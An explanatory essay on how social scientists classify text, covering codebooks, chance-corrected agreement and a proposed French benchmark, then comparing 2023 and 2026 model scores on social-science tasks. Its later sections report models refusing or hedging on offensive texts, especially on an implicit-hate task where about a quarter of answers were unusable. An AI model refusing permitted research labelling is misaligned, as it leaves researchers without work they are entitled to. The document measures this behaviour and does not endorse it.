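# Social-science text classification as a stress test for large language models

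## How do social scientists classify text?

Social scientists classify texts, such as news reports, parliamentary speeches, party manifestos or social media posts, by sorting them into categories that a researcher has defined, such as protest, populism or hate speech. The researcher can then count the texts in each category and use the counts to study, for instance, whether governing parties lose votes in districts that have seen many protests. For decades, students and research assistants read and labelled the texts. Since about 2023, researchers have given much of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can follow written instructions and label a large collection of texts quickly and cheaply.

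*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) contrasts "What is the capital of Italy?", which nearly everyone answers the same way, with "Is this comment toxic?", on which careful people disagree. Most categories that interest social scientists are like toxicity. People dispute their meanings, which also shift over time, and two attentive readers can interpret the same passage differently. For that reason, some researchers now propose classifying text into these categories as a test of language models as well as a use for them.

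### From a broad idea to a label

A construct is the abstract thing a study sets out to measure, such as protest or populism. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they need a way to get from the idea to the individual text. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe this process as four levels. The top level is the background concept, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. The next is the systematized concept, the particular meaning a researcher adopts for a study, usually as an explicit definition. The third level is indicators, the procedures for scoring cases, and the bottom level is the scores themselves. When the cases are texts, the scores are labels, and the definitions and scoring rules are usually in a codebook, the document that sets out which texts get which label. Researchers also move back up the levels, since odd labels in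 a trial round may lead them to rewrite a rule or even the definition.

The first step is trivial for a concept like "triangle," because everyone already means the same thing by it. For "democracy," at the other extreme, the researcher has to choose a meaning. Adcock and Collier add that this choice has limits, because scholars at any given time associate a fairly stable set of meanings with a word, and a researcher who strays outside that set risks being dismissed or misunderstood.

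In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) imagine a political scientist who suspects that large, peaceful protests in a semi-autocratic country reduce votes for the government by making other people less afraid to express opposition. Her definition of "protest" has to exclude violent events, because the supposed effect depends on peacefulness. A dictionary definition of a protest as a public show of dissent would include them. If she used only the word "protest", without a definition, whoever reads the text would have to decide whether violent events count. Halterman and Keith therefore argue that most social science needs a stipulative definition, one that an expert writes for a specific purpose.

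Researchers have written different definitions for different purposes. Halterman and Keith compared four codebooks in use: those of the Automatic Content Extraction programme (ACE), the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), the CAMEO scheme for coding political events, and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States.

| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
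|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | No, "a large number" required | No, three or more required | Yes, by implication | Yes, no size limit |
| Violence by the protesters | Yes | No | Yes, as the subclass "riot" | Yes |
| Online protest | Probably not | No | No mention | Yes |
| Labour strike | Yes | No | Yes, as a subclass | Not coded, for lack of resources |
| Gathering in favour of a policy | No mention | No | No, "diplomatic cooperation" | Coded as "rally" |

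A report that angry youths smashed the windows of businesses therefore does not count as a protest under ACLED's rules, because the participants are violent, but under the CCC's rules violence does not rule it out. Both labels are correct for their own codebook. It makes little sense to ask which of the four definitions is accurate, though a researcher can choose one that does not fit their theory.

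Labels are judged by two standards. They are reliable if repeated applications of the same rules give the same results, and valid if they capture the systematized concept. Labels can be reliable without being valid. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give the example of counting a keyword, which anyone can repeat exactly but which usually misses much of what the researcher meant. Looser instructions that rely on a reader's judgement may capture the concept better, but with more disagreement between readers. Nakamura et al. argue that any codebook that is both usable and valid keeps some ambiguity, and that this ambiguity is concentrated in some texts while others are easy to classify.

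### A street clash in Pakistan

The categories "riot" and "violent political demonstration" show how much classification depends on the rules. *Measuring political violence in Pakistan* (Bueno de Mesquita, Fair and colleagues, 2014) presents a dataset of 28,731 violent incidents between January 1988 and November 2011. Researchers call it BFRS, after the surnames of four of its makers. A team in Lahore went through *The Dawn*, Pakistan's main English-language newspaper, day by day and recorded every report of deliberate violence, or threat of it, with a political, economic, religious or social aim. The team put each incident into one of twelve categories, including these two.

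Suppose a newspaper reports a street fight between a crowd of students and another group. The incident is a riot if the other group is a rival student organisation, but a violent political demonstration if it is the police. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) reproduces the rules behind this distinction. A riot is a violent clash between two or more sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that turns violent, and no group involved may be a state force. A violent political demonstration is a mobilisation of crowds that responds to a political event and becomes violent at some point, whether the crowd or the police start the violence. However, two or more clashes around a single event count as a riot even if the police are involved.

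The codebook's examples show that these rules differ from ordinary usage. In one, an angry mob beat police officers who had raided a gambling den. Many newspaper readers would call that a riot, but the codebook classifies it as a violent political demonstration because the police took part, even though a gambling raid is hardly a political event. In another, rivals in a land dispute attacked two brothers and killed one of them. The codebook counts this as a riot because no political event lay behind it, though few people would call it one. An annotator (a person or model that assigns labels) who knows only the everyday meaning of "riot" will get both cases wrong. Halterman and Keith built behavioural tests to check whether language models make this kind of mistake.

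Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had to distinguish fights between social groups from fights between a crowd and the state because they wanted to study how groups and governments switch between forms of violence.

They also had a second team, at the University of Chicago, independently code a random tenth of the weeks. The Chicago team found 2,314 incidents and the Lahore team 2,534, a gap of about 9%. The gaps within categories were often wider. Lahore counted 442 terrorist attacks and Chicago 199, and Lahore counted 547 riots and violent political demonstrations combined, against Chicago's 363. Part of the difference arose because the Chicago team had only the Karachi edition of the newspaper and the Lahore team only the Lahore edition. But the Lahore annotators had also read consecutive days, often for a whole year, while the Chicago annotators saw isolated weeks. When a short item from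 December 1995 mentioned "armed youths" fleeing from police into a school, a Lahore annotator would have known that they belonged to the militias of a particular party, the MQM, which someone reading only that week could not have worked out. The comparison is a weak test of the codebook's reliability because it cannot separate the effect of background knowledge from that of the edition.

### The main kinds of task

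Besides coding events, as in BFRS, social scientists classify texts by topic. The Manifesto Project collects the programmes of political parties, and its annotators assign a topic label to each sentence or part of a sentence. The version of its scheme that Halterman and Keith used has 142 labels. A call for more money for schools, for example, belongs under education rather than welfare, because the welfare category expressly excludes education.

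Stance detection identifies the writer's position towards a given target, such as whether a post supports or denies a rumour. A frame is the angle from which a text presents an issue. For example, two articles may both oppose immigration, but one treats it as a matter of jobs and the other as a matter of crime. In hate speech detection, the annotator judges whether a post attacks people for belonging to a group. Social media companies also have a direct interest in this task because they need to apply their content policies to very large numbers of posts.

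Finally, social scientists classify text by whether it expresses concepts that scholars have coined or refined. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately include a hard case, climate securitization, which means presenting climate change as a security threat. The concept is probably rare in language models' training data, and even specialists in international relations find it hard to define.

### How models assign labels and how researchers score them

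A researcher can use a language model to classify text in two ways. In zero-shot labelling, the researcher gives the model instructions, perhaps the whole codebook, but no labelled examples. The researcher can also train the model further on labelled examples of the task, which produces a fine-tuned classifier. Zero-shot labelling takes far less work, because fine-tuning requires someone to label the training examples first.

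Either way, the researcher needs something to compare the output with. The standard choice is a gold label, the single label per text that counts as correct. When several people have labelled a text, researchers usually use the majority's choice, but often only one person has labelled it. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, observe that in standard practice one person labels the vast majority of examples, often more than 90%, and several people label only the small remainder, to measure their agreement.

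The simplest score is the share of texts on which the model matches the gold label. It misleads when a category is rare. Take 100 news reports of which 10 describe a protest. A model that answers "no" every time is right on 90% of them and has found nothing. Researchers therefore calculate an F1 score for each category from two quantities. Precision is the share of texts the model put into the category that belong there, and recall is the share of texts belonging there that the model found:

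F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The model that always answers "no" gets an F1 of 0 for protest and 0.95 for the rest, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47. A model that finds five of the ten protests and raises five false alarms is also right on 90% of the texts, but its F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.94, which give a macro-F1 of 0.72.

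Some researchers weight each category by its number of texts instead. On this weighted F1, the useless model scores 0.85 and the mediocre one 0.90, which makes both look respectable. Readers need to check which average each paper reports before comparing results. Halterman and Keith report weighted F1, and they found that fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 21,000 labelled reports raised its score on BFRS from 0.53 zero-shot to 0.82.

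### Agreement corrected for chance

Rare categories cause the same problem when researchers compare two annotators. For example, two people might read 100 texts and judge whether each contains a protest. Both say yes to 5, both say no to 85, and they disagree on 10. They agree on 90% of the texts, but most of that agreement is on texts that are obviously about something else. They agree on only 5 of the 15 texts in which at least one of them saw a protest.

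The usual remedy in the study of texts is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when their labels are no more related to the texts than if they had been assigned at random. The disagreement expected by chance is how often two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ. Those labels include 20 yeses (two from each of the 5 texts both annotators marked yes and one from each of the 10 they split on) and 180 noes, so two random labels would differ about 18.1% of the time. The annotators differed on 10% of the texts, so alpha is 1 − 10 ÷ 18.1, or about 0.45.

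For two annotators and a yes-or-no question, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a formula that leads straight to the result:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × o ÷ (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the total number of labels, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of noes and yeses, and o is the number of texts the two annotators labeled differently. With the figures above, alpha is 1 − 199 × 10 ÷ (180 × 20) = 0.447. If the two annotators had agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes and again disagreed on 10 texts, raw agreement would still be 90%, but alpha would be 0.80, because chance produces far more disagreement when yeses and noes are equally common. In Krippendorff's illustration, two observers agree on six items out of ten and reach an alpha of only 0.095.

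How high alpha should be depends on what the data are for. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) argue that agreement can be better than chance and the data still too poor to use. In their example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how good an election challenger's prospects looked, using a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76, which they call modest. They estimated a 95% probability that the true value was below 0.80, but only about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70, so the same data would fail the first minimum and pass the second. Alpha also depends on whether the scale is treated as ordered. Most disagreements were one step apart, and if all mismatches count equally, alpha drops to 0.48.

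### Two ways to treat disagreement

A low alpha can mean that the coders were careless, that the codebook has a gap, or that the text allows more than one reading. Plank distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from "human label variation", the differences that remain even when everyone has given their best judgement.

One approach is to resolve disagreements, by tightening the rules until people agree or by taking a majority vote. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of detailed rules in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave all of them the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group had to say whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Their agreement was only 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. The second group received detailed guidelines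 on what counts as hate speech and reached 0.78. The third group had the same question as the second but only a short definition, and reached 0.15, about as low as the first group.

The other response is to keep the disagreement as information. Aroyo and Welty object that precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators make choices they may not believe in. One set of guidelines they discuss told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Annotators therefore had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital when a sentence said she "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital", even though on one clear reading she had just left. Without such rules, disagreement among annotators can show which texts are vague. Aroyo and Welty's annotators all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first treatment for typhus expressed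 the relation "treats". They disagreed about a sentence on spraying insects with DDT in wartime because antibiotics were scarce, which only implies the link between drug and disease.

The agreement in Röttger and colleagues' second group shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but it leaves open whether the rule captures hate speech, so it does not answer this objection. Röttger and colleagues do not rank the two approaches. A company that moderates posts needs one policy, applied the same way each time, and should write detailed rules. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful should ask for personal judgements and keep them all. They criticise collecting labels without deliberately choosing either approach, because the labels then represent neither a single definition nor an identifiable range of views.

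In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and conclude that the field still mostly treats disagreement among annotators as noise to be resolved. They think this silences people who know something the majority does not. They cite a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. A majority vote in a group of mostly students would have erased that difference.

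Researchers who want to preserve such differences can replace the gold label with a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. Supporters of perspectivism go further. They keep every annotator's label and want models to account for the differences between people. The choice of label affects a model's score. If 11 of 20 annotators call a post hateful, a model that answers "hateful" with complete confidence is correct by the gold label, but it scores worse against the soft label because it gives no weight to the other 9 annotators' answer.

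## Why propose these tasks as a stress test for language models?

Researchers usually test a language model on a classification task to find out whether they can trust its labels. Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) want to use the same tasks to learn about the models themselves. In their position paper *BenCSSmark*, published in May, they argue that developers should test language models on social-science tasks, and they introduce a benchmark of these tasks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

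### The argument

The argument starts from the influence of benchmarks on developers, who compete on scores and advertise them. Abilities that no popular benchmark measures get little attention from developers, and nobody knows how good models are at them. According to Chatelain and colleagues, the popular benchmarks mostly measure precision, factual recall and narrow kinds of reasoning. Each item in these benchmarks has one right answer. For example, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

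Such tests, they write, don't measure the ability to interpret meaning in context, cope with ambiguity and weigh conflicting perspectives. The Lahore annotator who knew which party's militia the "armed youths" belonged to was reading in context. A sentence that only hints that antibiotics treat typhus is ambiguous, and a post that 11 of 20 people find hateful divides readers with different perspectives.

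Social-science tasks are supposed to require all of these abilities, since their texts come from particular places and periods and their categories and labels are disputable. A model without them should therefore do badly on these tasks even if its conventional scores are high, which is why Chatelain and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test. They conclude that performance on social-science tasks indicates a model's "broader generalization capacity", meaning its ability to deal with the variability, inconsistency and moral ambiguity of what people write.

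In machine learning, "generalisation" usually has the plainer meaning of doing well on data or tasks unlike those in a model's training. The paper also relies on this meaning. It proposes its tasks as tests partly because many are so specific to one study that nobody has measured how models perform on them. But a task can be new to a model without requiring interpretation, as sorting obscure customs forms might be, and no task stays new once developers start training for it. If social-science tasks are special, it must be because of the interpretation they require.

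The paper gives little evidence that current models are weak at such interpretation. It cites a 2023 review, by two of the same authors and others, to show that models' scores vary widely across tasks that look alike. It also cites a study in which Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, rated German content as more toxic than comparable English content. But the review predates all current models, and results from a purpose-built toxicity detector are weak evidence of what a general-purpose model can do.

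### Twenty-seven French datasets

BenCSSmark grew out of Pantagruel, a research project that builds language models for French text and speech. The project recruited social scientists to contribute tasks from their own disciplines. The team defines a social-science task as one that validly captures a social-scientific concept or question and that researchers have treated as the best way to measure what they were studying.

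At publication the benchmark had 27 datasets, all in French and all from published or ongoing research. Sixteen are yes-or-no tasks. In others, the model has to choose among as many as 24 categories, assign labels from a list of 115, or mark the exact words that contain a quotation. The table shows a selection.

| What the annotator looks for | Texts | Size | Who labelled them | Individual labels kept? |
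|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform pledges | Party programmes, 2015–2024 | 28,215 sentences | One expert | No |
| Unattributed quotes | National newspapers, 1945–2018 | 10,633 sentences | Two experts, three research assistants | No |
| Abusive comments | Political tweets, 2022–2023 | 2,152 tweets | One expert | No |
| Critical comments | Political tweets, 2022–2023 | 651 tweets | One expert | No |
| Framing of immigration | National newspapers, 2000–2019 | 1,601 paragraphs | One expert | No |
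| Appeals to authority | Radio opinion pieces, 2017–2023 | 900 paragraphs | Four research assistants | Yes |
| Non-neutral statements | Wikipedia pages on politicians, 2002–2024 | 130 passages | Five experts | Yes |

The tweet datasets come from Annina Claesson's study of how people address members of parliament online. Claesson wanted to know how many messages were critical without being hateful, and how many were supportive. No existing tool could separate these groups, so she built her own classifier. Computer scientists would call the task hate speech detection, a well-studied problem, but Claesson needed to distinguish between two kinds of hostile message. Chatelain and colleagues argue that their tasks are valuable because of how they differ from familiar ones, though they expect critics to object that most of them differ only slightly.

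The team wanted its selection to represent the way different disciplines approach a task. Finding frames in current social media posts and finding them in early 20th-century newspapers are both called "frame detection", but a social scientist would hardly consider them the same task. The team also wanted texts from varied genres, settings and periods, and to keep every annotator's label wherever possible.

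The collection meets these aims unevenly. The texts range from radio commentary to abstracts of academic articles, but they are all in one language and none dates from before 1945. Individual labels are available for only five of the 27 datasets: appeals to authority on the radio, appeals to the majority on the radio, appeals to the majority in politicians' speeches, political forecasts on the radio, and non-neutral statements on Wikipedia. A single expert labelled 13 of the other datasets, and a single research assistant labelled one more, so agreement between annotators cannot be calculated for these 14, just over half of the benchmark.

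Chatelain and colleagues defend the work of lone experts as detailed, plentiful and usually of excellent quality. That may be true, but researchers can't tell contested texts from clear ones when only one person has labeled them. The model also has to match one right answer per text, as on a conventional benchmark. At most five datasets can therefore directly test whether a model can deal with conflicting perspectives, which is central to the argument. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper article is about music, probably require little interpretation. The benchmark is better suited to testing reading in context. Its texts about gender, for instance, have labels for single sentences and for whole paragraphs, so researchers can compare how a model does on each.

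Outside researchers cannot yet run any of these tests because the data are closed for now. The team had planned an open repository, but much of the material is proprietary, such as newspaper archives, or may contain personal information. Keeping the data closed makes it harder for developers to train on the test items, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels. The paper does not report scores for any model. The parent project published results for its own text models in January 2026, but *Pantagruel* (2026) covers conventional French language tasks, such as tagging drug names and dosages in prescriptions, finding answers to questions in Wikipedia passages and parsing sentences.

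### Why mainstream evaluation has so few of them

Social scientists historically have not measured progress by benchmark scores, as machine-learning researchers do. They report how well a classifier performed in a given study, but they rarely put the labelled texts into a standard format or share them. Anyone who wants to build a benchmark has to track the datasets down and convert them one by one.

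Chatelain and colleagues observe that computer scientists who work on social questions concentrate on sentiment, hate speech, misinformation and stance, largely because these tasks have commercial uses that attract funding. By contrast, few companies need a tool that finds reform pledges in party programmes.

Social scientists also often define a category to fit a single research question. Two datasets can therefore measure different things under the same name, as the four codebooks for protest do, so a benchmark builder cannot simply merge them. Chatelain and colleagues see this variety as a strength, and they worry that a successful benchmark could reduce it by pushing researchers towards standard categories. They suggest tagging each dataset by period, discipline, cultural area and type of task, so that users can look at the results relevant to them instead of one overall score.

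The restrictions that closed BenCSSmark affect other projects too. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, wanted to build a public benchmark from social media posts but saw problems with users' consent, the platforms' terms and European privacy law. Haman avoided these problems by having language models write the posts.

### Earlier and rival benchmarks

Mainstream evaluation includes some social science. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, notes that the social sciences are among the 57 subjects of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. It also describes BIG-Bench, a suite of 204 tasks from researchers around the world, meant to test abilities that conventional benchmarks do not capture. But a sociology question tests what a model knows about the field, not whether it can do a sociologist's work. The social-science section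 of *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) covers law, intellectual property, education, psychology and finance. Other social-science benchmarks, such as *SocioBench* (2025), test whether models can stand in for survey respondents. Another of these, in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, compares data generated by 15 models with seven real surveys.

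There are closer predecessors, some of which Chatelain and colleagues do not mention. In *Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?*, Choi, Pei and colleagues (2023) had already complained that no comprehensive benchmark covered the social side of language. Their benchmark, SocKET, combines 58 tasks from 35 datasets on humour, offensiveness, emotion, trustworthiness and other social factors such as politeness. Zero-shot GPT-3.5 averaged 0.56 across the tasks on a mix of measures, compared with 0.32 for random guessing and 0.73 for the best fine-tuned classifier. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures no longer show what models can do, but the choice of tasks is still instructive. Choi and colleagues dropped any task on which a small fine-tuned model scored above 0.95. A benchmark built this way will look hard for models of its time, whether or not social language is hard for them in general.

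*Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 480 datasets on understanding and interacting with people. Chatelain and colleagues regard that project as mainly concerned with dialogue, often with the aim of improving chatbots. Li and colleagues also tested three models on samples from 18 of the datasets. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.95 at recognising what a user's query was for, but only 0.67 at recognising intended sarcasm. The sarcasm score looks like the kind of weakness a stress test should find, although part of the difficulty lay in the task, since crowd workers averaged 0.65 on it. The best of them reached 0.91, so a careful reader could clearly do better than the model.

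*TextClass Benchmark* (2024) introduced a continuing leaderboard for text classification in the social sciences. It ranks models with a version of the Elo system used in chess, and its organisers can replace the test texts with new, equivalent ones to check whether a model still performs well. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) assembled datasets for the related problem of placing texts on a scale, such as rating how emotionally intense a speech is.

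Two benchmarks from 2026 report scores for recent models, and their results differ widely. Haman's benchmark, ContentBench, begins with 1,000 invented posts about academic research, which models have to sort into sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral queries and descriptions of procedure. A post was included only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and Haman then checked the labels by hand. The ten best low-cost models matched between 97.2% and 99.8% of these labels. Weaker models had trouble with sarcasm, and the 59 models tested identified on average only 52% of the sarcastic critiques in the main set. Because the selection rule removed posts on which strong models disagreed, Haman interprets the high scores as performance on clear cases and does not extend them to borderline ones.

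In November, *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026) reported much lower scores. Its benchmark, ManifestoBench, contains 150,000 sentences or parts of sentences from 513 party manifestos in 48 countries and 32 languages. The model has to choose among 56 of the Manifesto Project's topic codes, which fall into seven broad policy domains. On a sample of 30,000, four of the stronger models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the right code between 30.9% and 48.4% of the time and the right domain between 53.1% and 65.4%. These figures may understate what the models could do on ordinary manifesto text, because the sample over-represents rare codes and Li and Fang ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning to keep the cost realistic for social scientists.

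Li and Fang also write that standard benchmarks reveal little about whether a model can make the fine distinctions of an established coding scheme. This supports the view that ordinary tests miss something, but making those distinctions is a different ability from handling conflicting perspectives. Each sentence in ManifestoBench has one official code, and a model succeeds by applying somebody else's rules exactly. A model could become very good at that without handling conflicting perspectives any better.

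In *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, Zaghouani (2026) proposed in June that benchmarks for the social sciences and humanities should accept several defensible answers to the same item. Scoring would reward appropriate uncertainty and penalise unjustified confidence. Zaghouani also wants experts to write the items in the language of the test, the categories to come from established theories, and the texts to be of the kind researchers study, such as parliamentary debates and newspaper editorials. Zaghouani has not built or tried out such a benchmark.

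BenCSSmark does well on language and realistic texts, while ContentBench, which uses invented posts, does not. Only the five BenCSSmark datasets with individual labels meet the criterion of having several defensible answers, and Chatelain and colleagues call for new ways to score even those but don't specify any. Zaghouani wants categories to come from established theory rather than ad hoc schemes, but Chatelain and colleagues value ad hoc categories because they are new to models. Categories from established theory are easier to defend as valid measures, but a model's training data is also more likely to include discussion of them.

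### Four claims to check

The stress-test argument combines four claims, which researchers can check separately.

The simplest reason for proposing these tasks is that current models do badly on them. Scores on ContentBench and ManifestoBench show that whether this is true depends heavily on the task and on how its designers chose the texts. It also depends on the date, since a result for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 is no evidence about a model from late 2026.

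The argument also assumes that the model is responsible for the failures, but a mismatch with the gold label can also come from an annotator's mistake, the codebook or the text itself. ManifestoBench contains 590 groups of identical passages repeated within the same manifesto, and in 161 of them the official codes conflict. The surrounding text may justify some of these differences, but Li and Fang gave the models only the passage itself and used the same prediction for every copy, so no model could have matched all the official codes in any of those 161 groups.

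Another claim is that conventional benchmarks miss these failures. Low scores on social-science tasks are not enough to show this, because a new test may just be harder than the old ones. If it ranked models in the same order as a mathematics test, developers would learn little from it about which model to prefer. Better evidence would be two models that score similarly on conventional benchmarks but clearly differ in how well they classify political texts.

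Finally, Chatelain and colleagues claim that scores on these tasks predict how well a model performs elsewhere. To check this, researchers would have to choose other tasks and show that the scores predict results on them better than conventional benchmark scores do. If conventional benchmarks miss what social-science tasks measure, the new scores should be a poor guide to some of the abilities those benchmarks test, so "elsewhere" cannot mean everything a model does. It might mean applying an unfamiliar category to an unfamiliar kind of text, but the paper does not name the tasks that the scores should predict.

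## How well do current models read meaning in context?

Researchers have given the same 18 social-science tasks to two generations of language models, one in 2023 and the other in September 2026. The two rounds are a broad test of the simplest claim in the stress-test argument, that current models do badly on such tasks.

### The same tasks, three years apart

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) put together 25 English-language benchmarks from psychology, political science, sociology, linguistics, literature and history. Twenty are classification tasks, and in the other five the model writes an explanation, a summary or a rewording. The texts range from single sentences and tweets to Reddit exchanges and whole news articles.

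Ziems and colleagues tested 13 models zero-shot, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several sizes of FLAN, an open model family. For most tasks, each model received a text, a question and a lettered list of options. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answer, the team used five versions of every prompt and averaged the scores. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019, on labelled examples of each task.

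The zero-shot models rarely beat it. On 8 of 17 tasks, the best zero-shot model reached moderate or good agreement with the gold labels, but on 5 its agreement was poor. Ziems and colleagues concluded that language models could join a team of human annotators but not replace one.

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) repeated 18 of the classification tasks with the same 7,977 test texts, gold labels and instructions. They left out two tasks in which the model does not choose from a fixed list. They tested 19 language models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran the OpenAI and Google models at a low reasoning setting, so those models might do better with more reasoning. But all the datasets were public before the models came out, so some models may have been trained on the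 answers.

The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The best 2026 model leads the fine-tuned classifier by the most on the tasks at the top.

| Task | GPT-4, 2023 | Best zero-shot model, 2023 | Best language model, 2026 | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical features of Indian English | 23.2 | 32.9 | 59.8 | 3.0 |
| Persuasion: did the argument change the other user's mind? | 28.6 | 53.9 | 75.0 | 33.3 |
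| Stance towards Donald Trump | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 36.1 |
| Semantic change: does a word have the same sense in two posts? | 21.2 | 56.9 | 84.9 | 62.3 |
| Discourse acts, such as question or disagreement | 16.7 | 50.6 | 71.1 | 49.6 |
| Persuasive strategy in requests for free pizza | 56.4 | 56.4 | 72.4 | 52.0 |
| Misinformation, from the headline alone | 26.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Ideology of a sentence | 60.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
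| Power: is this Wikipedia editor an administrator? | 42.0 | 56.9 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| Toxicity: will this conversation turn toxic? | 55.4 | 55.4 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| Ideology of a news article | 51.5 | 51.5 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Implicit hate: which of six types? | 3.7 | 32.3 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Humour | 61.3 | 61.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Figurative language: which of four types? | 17.5 | 62.3 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Politeness | 59.7 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
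| Emotion | 50.6 | 70.8 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Empathy | 6.4 | 35.9 | 31.4 | 71.6 |
| Character tropes in films | 44.9 | 44.9 | 26.2 | not published |

Using GPT-4 as the baseline exaggerates the progress since 2023. On figurative language, scores rose from GPT-4's 17.5 to 92.5, but the largest FLAN model had already reached 62.3. The best model of 2026 beats the best of 2023 on 14 of the 18 tasks, with gains of about 30 points on figurative language and on the ideology of news articles, 28 on semantic change and 27 on implicit hate. Scores on stance have not changed, and the newer models score lower on emotion, empathy and tropes. The trope figures are probably unreliable, since Ziems and colleagues' table also lists an impossible score of 36.9 for random guessing among dozens of tropes.

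The fine-tuned classifiers from 2023 still outscore the 2026 models on 9 of the 17 tasks for which Ziems and colleagues published a score. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude from this that the case for zero-shot labelling still rests on convenience, not accuracy. But the margin is below 10 points on eight of those nine tasks, and below 3 on four of them. The exception is empathy, where the margin is 40 points. Two of the 2026 models' wins also count for less, because the classifier had learned almost nothing on those tasks. Its score of 33.3 on persuasion is exactly what it would get by giving the same answer every time, and its 3.0 on Indian English is about what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

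The best language model varies by task. Among the language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is fairly cheap, comes first on seven tasks and Opus 5 comes first on four. Fable 5.1, which cost the most to run, comes first on none.

### Answers that nobody could score

Some of GPT-4's scores are so low that misreading is an unlikely cause. Suppose a task has k equally common categories and a model gives the same answer to every text. It finds all the texts in that category, and a share 1/k of its labels are right, so its F1 there is 2 ÷ (k + 1). It scores 0 for the other categories, so its average is:

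macro-F1 = 2 ÷ (k × (k + 1))

A model that always gives the same answer would get a macro F1 score of 33.3 on a task with two equally common categories, 16.7 with three and 4.8 with six. GPT-4 scored below this baseline, and much lower than GPT-3.5, on five tasks: semantic change (21.2), misinformation (26.9), persuasion (28.6), empathy (6.4) and implicit hate (3.7). This is more likely to be because many of its answers matched none of the options than because it made a consistent mistake, such as swapping "same sense" and "different sense". Ziems and colleagues scored answers by simple text matching, so "I can't tell from this headline" would have counted as wrong.

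In early trials by Ziems and colleagues, models hedged when uncertain, refused to deal with offensive language and made up their own categories. The team therefore told the models to pick an option even when unsure, and adjusted the settings to favour valid answers. GPT-4's scores suggest that these measures did not always work, though the team does not report how many of the model's answers were unusable.

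Unreadable answers are still a problem in the 2026 models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested. About three quarters of those in their study came from the implicit hate task, whose posts use the coded language of American hate groups. On that task, the 19 language models gave 2,387 unreadable answers out of 9,462, or about one in four. Mistral Medium gave 368 unreadable answers for 498 posts and scored 17.8, while Opus 5 gave 4 and had the top score of 59.7. The concentration of unreadable answers in one offensive dataset suggests refusals or hedging, although some models may also have replied that a post fitted none of the six types.

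Unreadable answers seem to have lowered the scores. Ibrahim and Zaki write that they excluded these answers from every measure, but their accuracy figures imply otherwise. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 232 readable answers, and its published accuracy is 25.5%. No whole number of correct answers out of 232 gives that figure, but 127 out of 498 does. If unreadable answers were counted as wrong, Haiku was right on 55% of the posts for which it gave a readable answer, Opus 5 on 60%, and Fable 5.1, which gave 92 unreadable or empty answers, on 63%. These percentages are not a fair ranking, because the posts that a model answers may be easier than those it avoids. They do show that most of the gap between Haiku and Opus on this task comes from how often each model gave a readable answer.

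A social scientist can't use a model to study hateful posts if it won't label them, whatever the reason. But an answer that can't be read as a label is little evidence of how well the model understands the posts.

### Which of the tasks test reading?

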